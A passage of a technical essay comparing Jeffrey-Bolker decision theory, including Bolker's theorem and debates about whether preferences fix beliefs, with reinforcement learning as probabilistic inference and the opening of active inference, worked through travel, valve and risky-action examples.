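The weight on V(A) is the probability of A given that one of the two is true. If agent 1 leaves the valve alone, there is either a leak or no leak. If its decision is not evidence about whether the valve leaks, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the desirability of leaving it alone is −10, as before. If it knew that it tends to neglect leaky valves, the weight on a leak would be higher.

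In Savage's theory, the value of a consequence doesn't depend on any probabilities. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, doubts that anything has such a value. One of Savage's consequences was a refreshing swim with friends, but a swimmer may get cramp and drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely these things are. Jeffrey's theory never has to reach an outcome whose value is independent of probabilities, and every desirability in it already depends partly on beliefs.

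### Bolker's theorem

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved which rankings of propositions fit this theory. Each ranking covers every proposition in a collection except the impossible one. The collection must contain the negations and disjunctions of its propositions, including infinite disjunctions. It must also be atomless, meaning that one can always split a proposition into more specific ones, for example by adding how a coin will land.

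The agent's ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. It must also meet two less familiar conditions.

**Averaging.** Suppose A and B cannot both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, it ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If it ranks A and B equally, it gives "A or B" the same rank.

**Impartiality.** Suppose no two of the propositions A, B and C can be true together, and the agent is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then it is also indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for any proposition D incompatible with A and with B.

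Averaging is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixtures because nobody can choose the proportions in which two propositions are mixed. The probabilities the propositions already have determine those proportions.

The Impartiality axiom provides a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. Let A and B have desirability 0 and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and let C have desirability 1 and a probability of 0.2. Then "A or C" has a desirability of 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67 and "B or C" has 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, because A is less likely than B and so pulls the average down less. The two are equal only if A and B are equally likely, and the axiom requires the same result whichever C the observer uses. Jeffrey defended the axiom by saying, "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome thinks it is no worse than Savage's P4, since both axioms make sense only to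 someone who already has expected utility in mind.

This test works only on propositions that the agent likes equally. The ranking provides no such test for propositions that differ in desirability, which is why probability and value can trade off.

Bolker's theorem states that, if the conditions hold, there are a P and a V obeying the averaging rule such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when V(A) is greater than V(B). A second pair, P′ and V′, represents the same ranking if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d for which

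P′(A) = P(A) [cV(A) + d]

V′(A) = [aV(A) + b] / [cV(A) + d]

subject to three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true
- cV(A) + d > 0 for every A in the ranking

A line of algebra explains the first and third conditions:

V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) [V(A) − V(B)] / { [cV(A) + d] [cV(B) + d] }

Both brackets in the denominator are positive, and so is ad − bc, so the two differences have the same sign and the agent's order of preference doesn't change. The second condition keeps the probability of T, which is certain to be true, at 1. If c is 0, then d is 1, the probabilities stay the same, and only the zero and unit of desirability can change, as in Savage's theory. Any other value of c changes the probability of every proposition that is better or worse news than T.

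### Two paths

A traveller comes to a fork and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds it is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller also thinks it is equally likely to take either path, whichever world it is in, so each of the four combinations of world and path has probability 1/4. This example uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

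| Event | P | V | 0.5V + 1 | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |

The four original desirabilities average 0, so V(T) is 0 and the conditions hold. With the original numbers, the left path has a desirability of (0.25 − 0.125)/0.5 = 0.25 and the right path −0.25. With the new numbers, the left path has a desirability of (0.25 − 0.125)/0.5625 = 0.222 and the right path (−0.25 + 0.125)/0.4375 = −0.286. The traveller goes left either way. The second traveller dreads the bandits twice as much as the first, but considers meeting them half as likely.

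The two travellers disagree about whether their own choice of path is evidence about where the city is. The first treats its path as independent of which world it is in. The second gives Left World a probability of 0.375/0.5625, or 2/3, if it goes left, and 0.125/0.4375, or 2/7, if it goes right.

In Savage's theory, a compensating change multiplies everything in a state by the same factor. In Jeffrey's theory, the factor depends on desirability, so the two events in Left World get factors of 1.5 and 0.5. Left World as a whole keeps its probability of 0.5, because learning that it is true would be neither good nor bad news, and any such proposition has a factor of 1.

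With d = 1, any c strictly between −1 and 1 is allowed. An observer who knows only the traveller's preferences could therefore put the probability of "left path, Left World" anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The two travellers can even disagree about which of two events is more likely. If we add two fair coin tosses that neither traveller cares about, the first thinks "left path, Left World, and the coins don't both land heads" is less likely than "right path, Left World" (0.1875 against 0.25), while the second thinks it is more likely (0.281 against 0.125).

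We can't tell the travellers apart by watching how they respond to evidence. When an agent learns E and updates by Bayes' rule, it gives A the desirability it previously gave to "A and E". Its new ranking was already part of its old one, so two agents who ranked all propositions the same way before learning E still do afterwards.

### When the probabilities are unique

The ranking fixes the probabilities in only one case, when V has no upper or lower limit. Any c other than 0 would then make cV + d negative for some proposition, so c must be 0 and P is unique.

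A desirability scale that is unbounded on only one side is not enough, and rescaling can produce one from a bounded scale. Suppose a traveller's prospects include ever worse ones whose desirabilities approach −1. Setting a, c and d to 1 and b to 0 turns a desirability of −0.99 into −99, and −0.999 into −999. Broome concludes that an unbounded scale need not mean that anything is extremely good or bad. He also notes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes preferences unbounded in both directions. Such preferences cannot have a best or worst proposition, but some bounded preferences also have neither. An observer would find it hard to establish that an agent's preferences are unbounded in both directions.

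Savage's theory rules out unbounded utility, because someone could combine ever better prizes into a gamble of infinite value, as in the St Petersburg game, where the prize doubles with every toss. Jeffrey's theory has no such gambles, which also explains why it pins down probabilities and values less tightly. Suppose a die throw puts the traveller on the left path in Left World on 1 to 4, and on the left path in Right World on 5 or 6. With the original numbers, this gamble is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5, exactly as much as the right path in Right World. With the new numbers, the gamble is worth 0.222 and the right path in Right World is worth 0.4. A traveller with the new numbers would therefore prefer that path to the gamble, while one with the original numbers would be indifferent, so this one comparison would distinguish them.

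But no die can determine which world the traveller is in, so to answer a question about one that does, the agent would have to imagine that cause and effect worked differently. Broome gives the example of a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather, and he reports that Jeffrey considered avoiding such questions the main advantage of his theory.

### Preferences as arrows

Vladimir Nesov, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who write on the theory of rational agents, have put Bolker's result in geometric form. They represent each proposition as an arrow from the origin of a plane. The arrow's horizontal coordinate is P and its vertical coordinate is P × V, so its slope is V, and steeper upward arrows are better news. When A and B are incompatible, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows. The arrow for the left path is (0.25, 0.25) in Left World and (0.25, −0.125) in Right World. These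 add up to (0.5, 0.125), the arrow for the left path overall, which has a slope of 0.25.

The averaging rule is now the addition of arrows, which any linear map of the plane preserves. A map also preserves the order of the slopes if it doesn't turn the plane over and every arrow still points to the right. The condition on ad − bc, the map's determinant, ensures the first, and the condition on cV + d ensures the second. The change in the table keeps every arrow at its height and moves its tip sideways by half that height, to the right for good news and to the left for bad. The tip of the left path's arrow moves to (0.5625, 0.125).

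On one reading, probability and value are inseparable because the agent's attitudes form a set of vectors, one for each event, and an observer chooses which direction to call "probability". In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski reaches the related conclusion that a rational agent doesn't need a utility function defined on complete worlds. It needs only expectations about events, and these expectations must satisfy the averaging rule.

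His example is a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from the full record of days, because it would search forever on a record without a press. The agent can still easily keep track of the expected value. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it will someday press the button, the expected value is 8. If that probability falls to 50% after many days without a press, the expected value falls to 0. A reviewer of the essay objected that Jeffrey and Bolker don't specify what language the propositions are in or how the propositions' desirability should respond to observations, and also doubted that anyone needs utilities that no program can compute.

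The other reading is that the picture shows only how little information preferences contain. Its only data are slopes, so it could hardly have yielded a unique horizontal axis. An agent may have beliefs that don't depend on its preferences, governed by consistency rules that don't mention wants, and these would supply the axis. The two-path example favours this reading. Suppose the traveller is equally confident that it will take the left path in Left World and that it will take the right path there. Then 0.25(1 + c) = 0.25(1 − c), so c is 0. This single judgement of confidence removes all the freedom that the theorem allowed, leaving only the first traveller's probabilities.

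### Two ways to recover the beliefs

Joyce builds such judgements into the theory. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his 1999 book, the agent ranks propositions both by how confident it is in them and by how much it wants them. Joyce treats the confidence ranking as primitive and does not define it in terms of the desire ranking. He calls it wrong-headed to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire.

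An axiom he calls Coherence connects the rankings. For its simplest form, take two incompatible propositions, a good one X₁ and a bad one X₂, and a second such pair, Y₁ and Y₂. Suppose the agent likes X₁ and Y₁ equally, likes X₂ and Y₂ equally, and is equally confident of X₂ and Y₂. Then it must weakly prefer "X₁ or X₂" to "Y₁ or Y₂" exactly when it is at least as confident of X₁ as of Y₁. The agent should prefer the disjunction whose good proposition is more likely to be true, given that the disjunction is true. Together with other axioms on each ranking, Coherence makes P unique and V unique except for its zero and unit.

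Joyce's theorem also covers what the agent believes and prefers on the supposition that something is true. One of its axioms is that supposing something does not change the value of any fully specific outcome, so suppositions change preferences only by changing beliefs. The theory therefore assumes separation under evidence.

The drawback is that choices alone no longer settle what someone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory for a related reason, since many of them distrust claims about beliefs that go beyond what preferences reveal. Joyce doesn't regard this gap between preferences and beliefs as a defect, because he thinks no reasonable conditions on preference should be strong enough to close it.

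The philosopher Richard Bradley still relies only on preferences, but he adds conditionals such as "if this is Left World, I go left" to what the agent ranks. Consider the plan "left if this is Left World, right if it is Right World". Suppose the traveller values it as Savage would value an act, weighting each branch by the probability of its condition. With the original numbers, the plan is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as the plain proposition "my path suits the world I am in". With the new numbers, the plan is worth 0.533 and the proposition 0.545. The two travellers' preferences now differ, because the first is indifferent between the plan and the proposition while the second prefers the proposition. The traveller can't carry out the plan without knowing which world it is in, but this comparison is easier to make than one involving a die that can change geography.

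### Whether the probabilities are real

Both repairs assume that there is a belief to recover. A constructivist denies this and treats probabilities as a summary of preferences. A realist thinks probabilities describe a state of mind that exists apart from preferences and helps to cause them. "Credence" means a degree of belief in the realist's sense.

Zynda (2000) pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that even when preferences determine a unique probability, they do so only within the expected-utility framework. The same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, the observer can replace each probability p with 9p + 1. Agent 1's degrees of belief then become 1.9 for a leak and 9.1 for a sound valve. These add up to 11, but the belief that the valve either leaks or is sound gets only 10. To keep the agent's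 preferences the same, the observer multiplies each outcome's utility by its new degree of belief, subtracts that utility once, and adds up the results. Leaving the valve alone comes to 1.9 × (−100) + 100 = −90, and inspecting it comes to −45. Both are nine times the old values of −10 and −5, so the agent still inspects.

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object to inferring beliefs from preferences at all. One can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. Similarly, if Sherlock Holmes kept all his preferences but acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires, the representation theorem would wrongly assign him the same beliefs and desires as before.

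They pose a dilemma for anyone who identifies belief with the theorem's P. If this is a claim about real people, psychological experiments count against it, since they have repeatedly found people violating the axioms and failing to maximise expected utility. If it is a definition, it cannot be refuted but may have nothing to do with what anyone means by belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes grant that preferences could diverge from beliefs in this way, but hold that expected utility is still the best explanation of preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms. That reply is weaker in Jeffrey's theory, where many expected-utility descriptions fit equally well and an observer needs some further reason to choose among them.

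Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares views on which of these descriptions really differ. A numerical realist holds that only one set of numbers can be correct. A scalar realist also accepts a change of unit, as from fractions to percentages. A structural realist, the position Elliott finds most plausible, also accepts Zynda's scale, as long as the rule for combining beliefs with utilities changes to match. All three reject the compensating change with state-dependent utilities, which can reverse the order in which an agent considers events likely. Only a constructivist sees no meaningful difference between the descriptions before and after that change.

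Jeffrey's transformation belongs with that last case. The first traveller assigns probability 0.25 to both "left path, Left World" and "right path, Left World", while the second assigns them 0.375 and 0.125. Relabelling can't account for this difference, because it would replace both 0.25s with the same number. For all three kinds of realist, the travellers have different beliefs, even though the difference can't be detected from their rankings.

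### News and effects

The Q values of reinforcement learning look a lot like Jeffrey's desirabilities. Both average over the ways an action may turn out, with weights that are conditional on the action. But Jeffrey's weights reflect what the agent would infer from learning that it takes the action, while an MDP's transition probabilities describe what the action causes.

Broome illustrates the difference with a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who thinks as you do. If both of you are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you are 90% sure that your twin will do whatever you do. Being nice then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and being nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and you get more by being nasty whatever your twin does, so most decision theorists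 conclude that you should be nasty. Broome accepts this, but argues that Jeffrey's theory is still right about value, because you would have good reason to be pleased if you learned that you were going to be nice.

A designer who models this game as an MDP, with the twin's move as part of the environment, gives that move the same probabilities after either action, and the agent learns to be nasty. In the two-path problem, the designer gives Left World a probability of 0.5 after either path. That assumption alone forces c to be 0, because with any other c the path and the world are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds a similar assumption in Savage's theory, whose sure-thing principle is plausible only if the states are independent of the acts. It counts this against Savage because he wanted to derive the agent's beliefs from preferences but had to presuppose some of them. The designer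 of an MDP isn't trying to do this, so the objection doesn't apply.

An experimenter can also check transition probabilities without knowing what the agent wants. If the experimenter arranges 100 trips down each path, and chance picks the world separately for each trip, the first traveller's beliefs imply about 50 arrivals in Left World on each path. The second traveller's beliefs imply about 67 on the left path and 29 on the right.

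Old records are less reliable than such a trial. Suppose the travellers on record had guides who knew a little about the country and led them left 75% of the time in Left World and 37.5% in Right World. Then 2/3 of those who went left were in Left World, as were 2/7 of those who went right. A learner that mistook these frequencies for the effects of the paths would have exactly the second traveller's beliefs but still the first traveller's rewards. It would value the right path at 2/7 × (−1) + 5/7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07, when the true value is −0.25. If the left path were closed and staying at home were worth 0, it would go right when it should stay at home. The second traveller, with the same beliefs but a reward of −2 for the bandits, would stay at home.

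## Reinforcement learning as inference, with reward written as a likelihood

RL as inference, also called control as inference, rewrites an MDP so that it contains only probabilities. It turns each reward into the probability of an invented event, then uses Bayes' rule to compute how likely the agent is to have taken each action, given that these events happened. Those probabilities become the agent's policy.

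In 1960 Rudolf Kalman described an early case, in which an algorithm for estimating a system's states also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov formulated a class of MDPs solvable by inference, and Hilbert Kappen later reached the same solution from a continuous-time theory. Brian Ziebart used an equivalent model in 2010 to learn reward functions from behaviour. Sergey Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) brought this work into one framework, and much of the later literature starts from it.

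Writing reward as a likelihood is useful in practice because many methods for approximate inference can then be used to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning* adds that these methods can learn from data that another policy collected, without the noisy corrections this usually requires.

### The optimality variable

For each time step t, Sergey Levine adds a yes-or-no event O_t to the MDP. This is the optimality variable, and its probability depends on the reward:

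p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

A reward of 0 gives a probability of 1, a reward of −1 gives 0.37 and a reward of −4 gives 0.018. Positive rewards would give probabilities above 1, so the designer first subtracts the largest possible reward from every reward. One can picture O_t as the output of a machine that randomly marks each step "optimal" with the probability set by its reward, though nothing in the world corresponds to O_t.

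The exponential is used because it makes probabilities multiply where rewards add. The probability that every step gets a stamp is the product of the separate probabilities, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum.

The agent also needs a prior over its own actions, p(a|s), which is usually uniform. Write τ for a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions. If every step got a stamp, Bayes' rule gives

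p(τ | all O_t = 1) ∝ p(s₁) Π p(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) × exp(Σ r(s_t, a_t))

The factors before the multiplication sign are the prior probability of the trajectory. The last factor is the likelihood, which contains all the rewards. The policy is the posterior probability of each action, given the current state and a stamp on every step from now on.

### Soft values

The agent computes this policy backwards from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the logarithm of the probability that every remaining step gets a stamp if the agent takes action a in state s, and let V(s) be the same logarithm before it has chosen an action. Then

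V(s) = log Σ p(a|s) exp Q(s, a)

If each action has only one possible result s′, then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). This is the Bellman equation with a softer operation in place of the maximum, so Q and V are called soft value functions. When one action is much better than the rest, it dominates the sum in V, and V is close to the usual maximum, apart from a constant. The agent takes action a with probability p(a|s) exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

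Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, give the example of a runner in a mountain race who chooses first between a ridge and a forest, then between two trails. On the ridge, one trail leads quickly to the finish and counts as a certain success, while the other ends in a chasm. Both forest trails reach the finish more slowly and count as a success with probability 3/4.

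With a uniform prior at each fork, the ridge leads to success with probability 1/2 and the forest with probability 3/4. The runner therefore takes the ridge 40% of the time and the forest 60%. But on the ridge, the same method would pick the right trail with certainty, so the ridge is the better path.

Karwowski and Douglas call such a policy incoherent, because the first choice is made as if the later ones will follow the prior. They prove that retraining the agent on its own choices reduces this incoherence. If each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior, the runner takes the ridge 47% of the time after the second round and 90% after the tenth.

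When actions have deterministic results, the posterior policy is also the one that maximises expected reward plus entropy, so the original runner can be described this way too. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log p, which is highest when they are equal. Taking the forest lowers reward by log(4/3) = 0.29, but it leaves two equally good trails to choose between, which adds log 2 = 0.69 in entropy. The 40% and 60% therefore fit a runner that wrongly believes it will choose at random later, but they also fit one that knows exactly what it will do and likes having a choice.

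### A safe action and a risky one

A different problem arises when chance affects the result. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of −1, and a risky one gives 0 or −4 with equal probability. The expected rewards are −1 and −2, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent prefers the safe action.

Now let an agent try each action 1,000 times and let the machine stamp the trials.

| Action and reward | Trials | Expected number with a stamp |
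|---|---|---|
| Safe, −1 | 1,000 | 368 |
| Risky, 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Risky, −4 | 500 | 9 |

Of the 877 trials with a stamp, 509 involved the risky action, so an agent that conditions on the stamp takes that action 58% of the time. Conditioning also raises the agent's probability that the risky action will turn out well from 0.5 to 500/509, or 0.98, which means the reward has changed its belief about a chance outcome.

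In the general formula, the soft value of an action with uncertain results is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp V(s′)

This Bellman equation averages exp V over the next states instead of V, so one very good next state can outweigh several bad ones. The risky action therefore gets a higher value (log 0.509 = −0.675) than the safe one (−1). Sergey Levine warns that the resulting policies are risk-seeking and can have disastrous outcomes.

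Some practical systems make a similar mistake without using an optimality variable. They learn which actions preceded high returns in recorded data, then act as if they were about to get a high return. Karwowski and Douglas report that such systems fail systematically in environments with randomness, because the data don't show whether a high return came from a good decision or from luck.

The agent's choices are consistent with correct beliefs and a taste for risk, because the weights 0.368 and 0.509 are also the expected values of exp(r) under the correct probability of 0.5. The choices therefore don't show that the agent holds a false belief. But 0.98 is wrong as a forecast. In 100 trials of the risky action, about 50 will turn out well, while a person who used the posterior to predict them would expect 98. The designer's original P and r are still stored separately, and the error comes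 from treating the posterior as a world model.

### Holding the world fixed

One can also find the exact posterior by optimisation. It is the distribution q over trajectories that maximises

expected total reward under q − KL(q‖p)

where p is the prior distribution over trajectories. For the risky action alone, moving the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.98 raises the expected reward by 1.93 and costs 0.60 in KL divergence. The optimisation accepts the bargain. In effect, it treats the world as something the agent can push around for a price.

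Sergey Levine's remedy is to forbid the purchase. The agent still looks for the q closest to the posterior, but q must use the true transition probabilities, and only the policy can vary. With a uniform action prior, the transition terms cancel, and what remains to maximise is the sum over time steps of expected reward plus the entropy of the policy. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

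which averages over next states in the ordinary way. The risky action is worth −2 again, the weights are exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−2) = 0.135, and the agent takes the safe action 73% of the time. It gives up some reward for variety: its expected reward is −1.27, where always playing safe would earn −1.

This procedure is structured variational inference, a standard kind of approximate inference in which one restricts the form of q and then finds the best fit. Such approximations are usually needed because the exact answer is too hard to compute, but here the exact answer is easy to compute and wrong. Bayes' rule allows both the policy and the transition probabilities to respond to the stamps. The designer has to restrict that response to the policy, knowing that an agent controls its actions but not its luck. This restriction restores the separation between reward and belief that was present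 in the MDP but lost in the exact posterior. Levine finds the fix "a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from the original framework.

Fixing the dynamics also restores some of the observer's ability to tell beliefs from rewards. Suppose a second agent believes the risky action turns out well with probability 0.982 and assigns a reward of −0.675 to both outcomes. Exact conditioning uses only the product of each outcome's probability and exp(r), and these products are 0.5 and 0.009 for both agents. The two agents therefore have the same posterior over actions and outcomes, because the difference in their rewards fully offsets the difference in their beliefs. When the dynamics are fixed, however, the first agent plays safe 73% of the time and the second only 42%.

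Even with the fix, however, different combinations of action prior and values can still produce the same behavior. An agent with a uniform action prior that values the safe action at −1 and the other at −2 acts just like one that values both equally but has a prior of 0.73 for the safe action. Levine notes that a designer can always move the action prior into the reward, which matters when developers fine-tune a language model with a KL penalty.

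The size of the rewards matters too. Multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing for an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but under exact conditioning it changes both the ranking of actions and the inferred odds. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, include a risk parameter λ that multiplies the rewards, and then divide the resulting logarithm by λ to return to the original scale. For the example, this gives:

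| λ | Value of the safe action | Value of the risky action | Inferred chance that the risky action turns out well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −1.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.675 | 0.98 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.07 | 1.00 |

The ranking reverses at a λ of about 0.61. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the limit as λ approaches 0 recovers ordinary planning for expected reward if the agent then picks the best policy instead of sampling one. They conclude that planning is a distinct type of inference, and that the usual types suit only environments with little randomness.

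Researchers are still working around the problem. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) lists "optimistic inference" as a known challenge for the approach. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) adopts the fix from Levine's tutorial and lets only the policy vary. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the optimality variable and puts a distribution over whole policies, weighting each by the exponential of its expected return. In the example, this again gives the safe policy a probability of 73%. There is no inferred luck to correct, because the expected return already uses the true probabilities.

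### Conditioning on success and conditioning on an act

In Jeffrey's theory, too, the agent evaluates an action by conditioning. Evidential decision theory uses Jeffrey's theory to guide action, and *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) describes it as prescribing the action we would observe if we had obtained the maximum average utility. This description makes the resemblance to reinforcement learning as inference look very close.

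Jeffrey's agent supposes only that it takes the risky action. If the action is no evidence about how the chance event will turn out, the good outcome keeps its probability of 0.5. The action's desirability, which is an average over the outcomes, is then −2, so the agent chooses the safe action. The inference agent also supposes that it has succeeded, which is evidence that the chance event turned out well, whatever the agent believes about its own acts.

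So Jeffrey's agent can be misled only by a correlation between its act and the world, as with the twin in the prisoner's dilemma. Exact conditioning creates a correlation wherever chance affects the reward, and always favours outcomes with higher reward. The probabilities change much as they do from the first traveller to the second, but the rewards do not change to compensate, so the agent's preferences change.

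Fixing the dynamics doesn't remove Jeffrey's kind of correlation, because it only holds P(s′|s, a) at whatever the designer supplied. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an evidential model needs only observations of similar agents, not experiments. If the designer had estimated P from such observations, as with the travellers whose guides knew the country, fixing P would preserve the error that the correlation introduced.

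### What the agent doesn't know

So far the agent has known the probabilities and the rewards. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that the usual version of RL as inference doesn't account for an agent that still has to learn them. Its "posterior" depends only on expected rewards, so it treats two actions with the same expected reward the same way, even if the agent knows everything about one and nothing about the other.

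The counterexample has N actions, none of which affects the rewards available later. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. The remaining actions all give slightly less than 1. If there are more than a few rounds, the agent should clearly try action 2 once to learn which reward it gives.

Regret is an agent's total shortfall in reward compared with one that knew the rewards from the start. Trying action 2 immediately adds no regret if its reward is 2. If its reward is −2, the agent incurs a regret of 3 once and then switches to action 1, so the average regret is 1.5, the lowest possible. Thompson sampling is an older method that draws one possible environment at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. Here it may wait a few rounds before trying action 2, and its average regret is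 2.

Soft Q-learning, the standard algorithm of the inference approach, weights each action by exp(β × expected reward), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. Action 2 has an expected reward of 0, and every other action has an expected reward of about 1. With ten actions, the agent tries action 2 in only 3.9% of rounds when β = 1 and 0.55% when β = 3. Its regret grows in proportion to N even at the best setting, where β is close to 0 and the agent chooses almost at random.

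K-learning fixes this by changing where the average is taken. In the example, it averages exp(β × reward) over the agent's beliefs, whereas soft Q-learning uses exp(β × average reward). For action 2 with β = 1, the K-learning value is (e² + e⁻²)/2 = 3.76, which exceeds the 2.72 for action 1. The agent now tries action 2 in 13% of rounds, or 53% with β = 3. O'Donoghue and colleagues give an upper bound of 2.2 on the regret, regardless of the number of actions.

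The same operation made the risky action look good, but the source of the uncertainty was different. The agent learns nothing about the next trial from a lucky result of the risky action, so optimism about that action just loses money. The payoff of action 2 is unknown but fixed, so one optimistic trial is enough to learn it. In longer problems, K-learning accounts for this difference by averaging over next states in the ordinary way and adding a reward bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats an action.

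O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent reaches the only large reward by moving right at every step, with a small penalty each time. The number of episodes soft Q-learning needed grew exponentially with the size of the grid, while K-learning and Thompson sampling did well. They accept that algorithms from the inference approach are easy to implement and perform very well when exploration isn't the main difficulty. They object partly to words like "posterior", which suggest that the agent has reasoned about its uncertainty when it hasn't.

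### Optimality as a fact about the world

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, replace the invented event with a real one. A state and action are optimal at a given step if an agent following the best policy from the start would reach that state and take that action at that step. This is either true or false in a given environment, so an agent that doesn't know the environment can assign it a probability.

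A chain of L states illustrates the definition. At each state, the agent can leave with zero reward or move right for a tiny negative reward. The last state gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. The only plans that could be optimal are leaving at once and going all the way to the end. Soft Q-learning leaves with probability 0.5 at every state, so with 20 states it would take about half a million episodes to reach the end. It repeatedly moves a few steps right and then leaves, which loses reward whether the last state gives 1 or −1.

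An agent that uses the new probability also leaves at the first state half the time. But once it has moved right, it conditions on having acted optimally so far, which is possible only if the last state gives a reward of 1. It therefore continues to the end, which it reaches in two episodes on average. Thompson sampling does equally well, and Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that its average behaviour matches their probability exactly.

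Conditioning on success again makes a good environment look likelier, but the agent uses this conditioning only to keep its plan consistent. For other purposes, its belief about the last state stays at 0.5 until the agent reaches that state.

The exact probability is too hard to compute in most problems. Their approximation, VAPOR, chooses the probabilities d(s, a) of visiting each state and action so as to maximise

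Σ d(s, a) [E r(s, a) + σ(s, a) √(−2 log d(s, a))]

where E r is the expected reward and σ measures how uncertain the agent is about it. The second term rewards the agent for visiting places it is unsure about, and for spreading its visits among them. Where σ is 0, the term vanishes and only expected reward counts. The entropy term in the usual version never goes away, however much the agent has learned, unless someone lowers it. In their tests on 57 Atari games, a simplified VAPOR matched the peak performance of a comparable agent in about half as many frames, and that of the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two-thirds as many.

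*EUBRL* (2025) keeps the invented optimality variable and adds a second yes-or-no variable, whose probability reflects how little the agent knows about an action. The agent mostly pursues information when that probability is high and reward when it is low. The quantity it maximises therefore changes with the evidence, even though the designer's goal stays the same. The bonuses in K-learning and VAPOR have the same effect, so an observer who recorded only the combined reward could mistake a gain in knowledge for a change of goal.

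*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) instead includes the agent's ignorance in the model. In its bandit problem, each arm has a hidden state that drifts over time, and the agent conditions on all its future steps being optimal. This raises the probability of hidden states that would give high rewards, so the agent explores without any added bonus. Some of this optimism is about what the agent doesn't know, which is useful, but some is about luck, because the states also drift by chance. For each arm, the agent computes a forecast from past rewards alone and a second distribution that is not a forecast, because it also assumes future success.

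## Active inference, with preferences written as priors

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, associated with Karl Friston of University College London. Like RL as inference, it treats choosing an action as a problem in probability, but it represents preferences with a probability distribution over observations instead of an optimality variable. The distribution gives high probability to the observations the agent seeks, and the agent acts to make the world fit it. For example, an animal that needs to be warm "expects" to feel warm, and moves into the sun when it doesn't. Researchers disagree about whether such an expectation is really a belief.

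### The generative model

An active inference agent has a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden states, observations and plans. The model contains the transition and observation probabilities of a POMDP, but no reward. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions. The active inference literature calls it a "policy", which is confusing because in reinforcement learning a policy can choose a different action in each state.

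The agent tries to keep its surprise, −log p(o), low. Calculating p(o) exactly means summing over every hidden state that could have produced the observation o, which is usually too much work. The agent therefore minimises a quantity called variational free energy:

F = KL(q(s)‖p(s|o)) − log p(o)

Here q(s) is the agent's approximate belief about the hidden state. A KL divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. This part of the theory is ordinary belief updating, because lowering F brings q(s) closer to the posterior that Bayes' rule would give.

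The agent can't score a plan this way, because the plan's observations haven't happened yet. It has to average over the observations it predicts and judge them by a preference prior, C(o). This is a probability distribution over observations in which a higher probability means the agent wants the observation more.

### Expected free energy

Write q(s|π) and q(o|π) for the states and observations that the agent predicts under plan π. To score the plan, the agent uses a biased model, p(s|o)C(o), in which the preference prior takes the place of its forecast of observations. The expected free energy of the plan at one future time step is

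G(π) = E[log q(s|π) − log p(s|o) − log C(o)]

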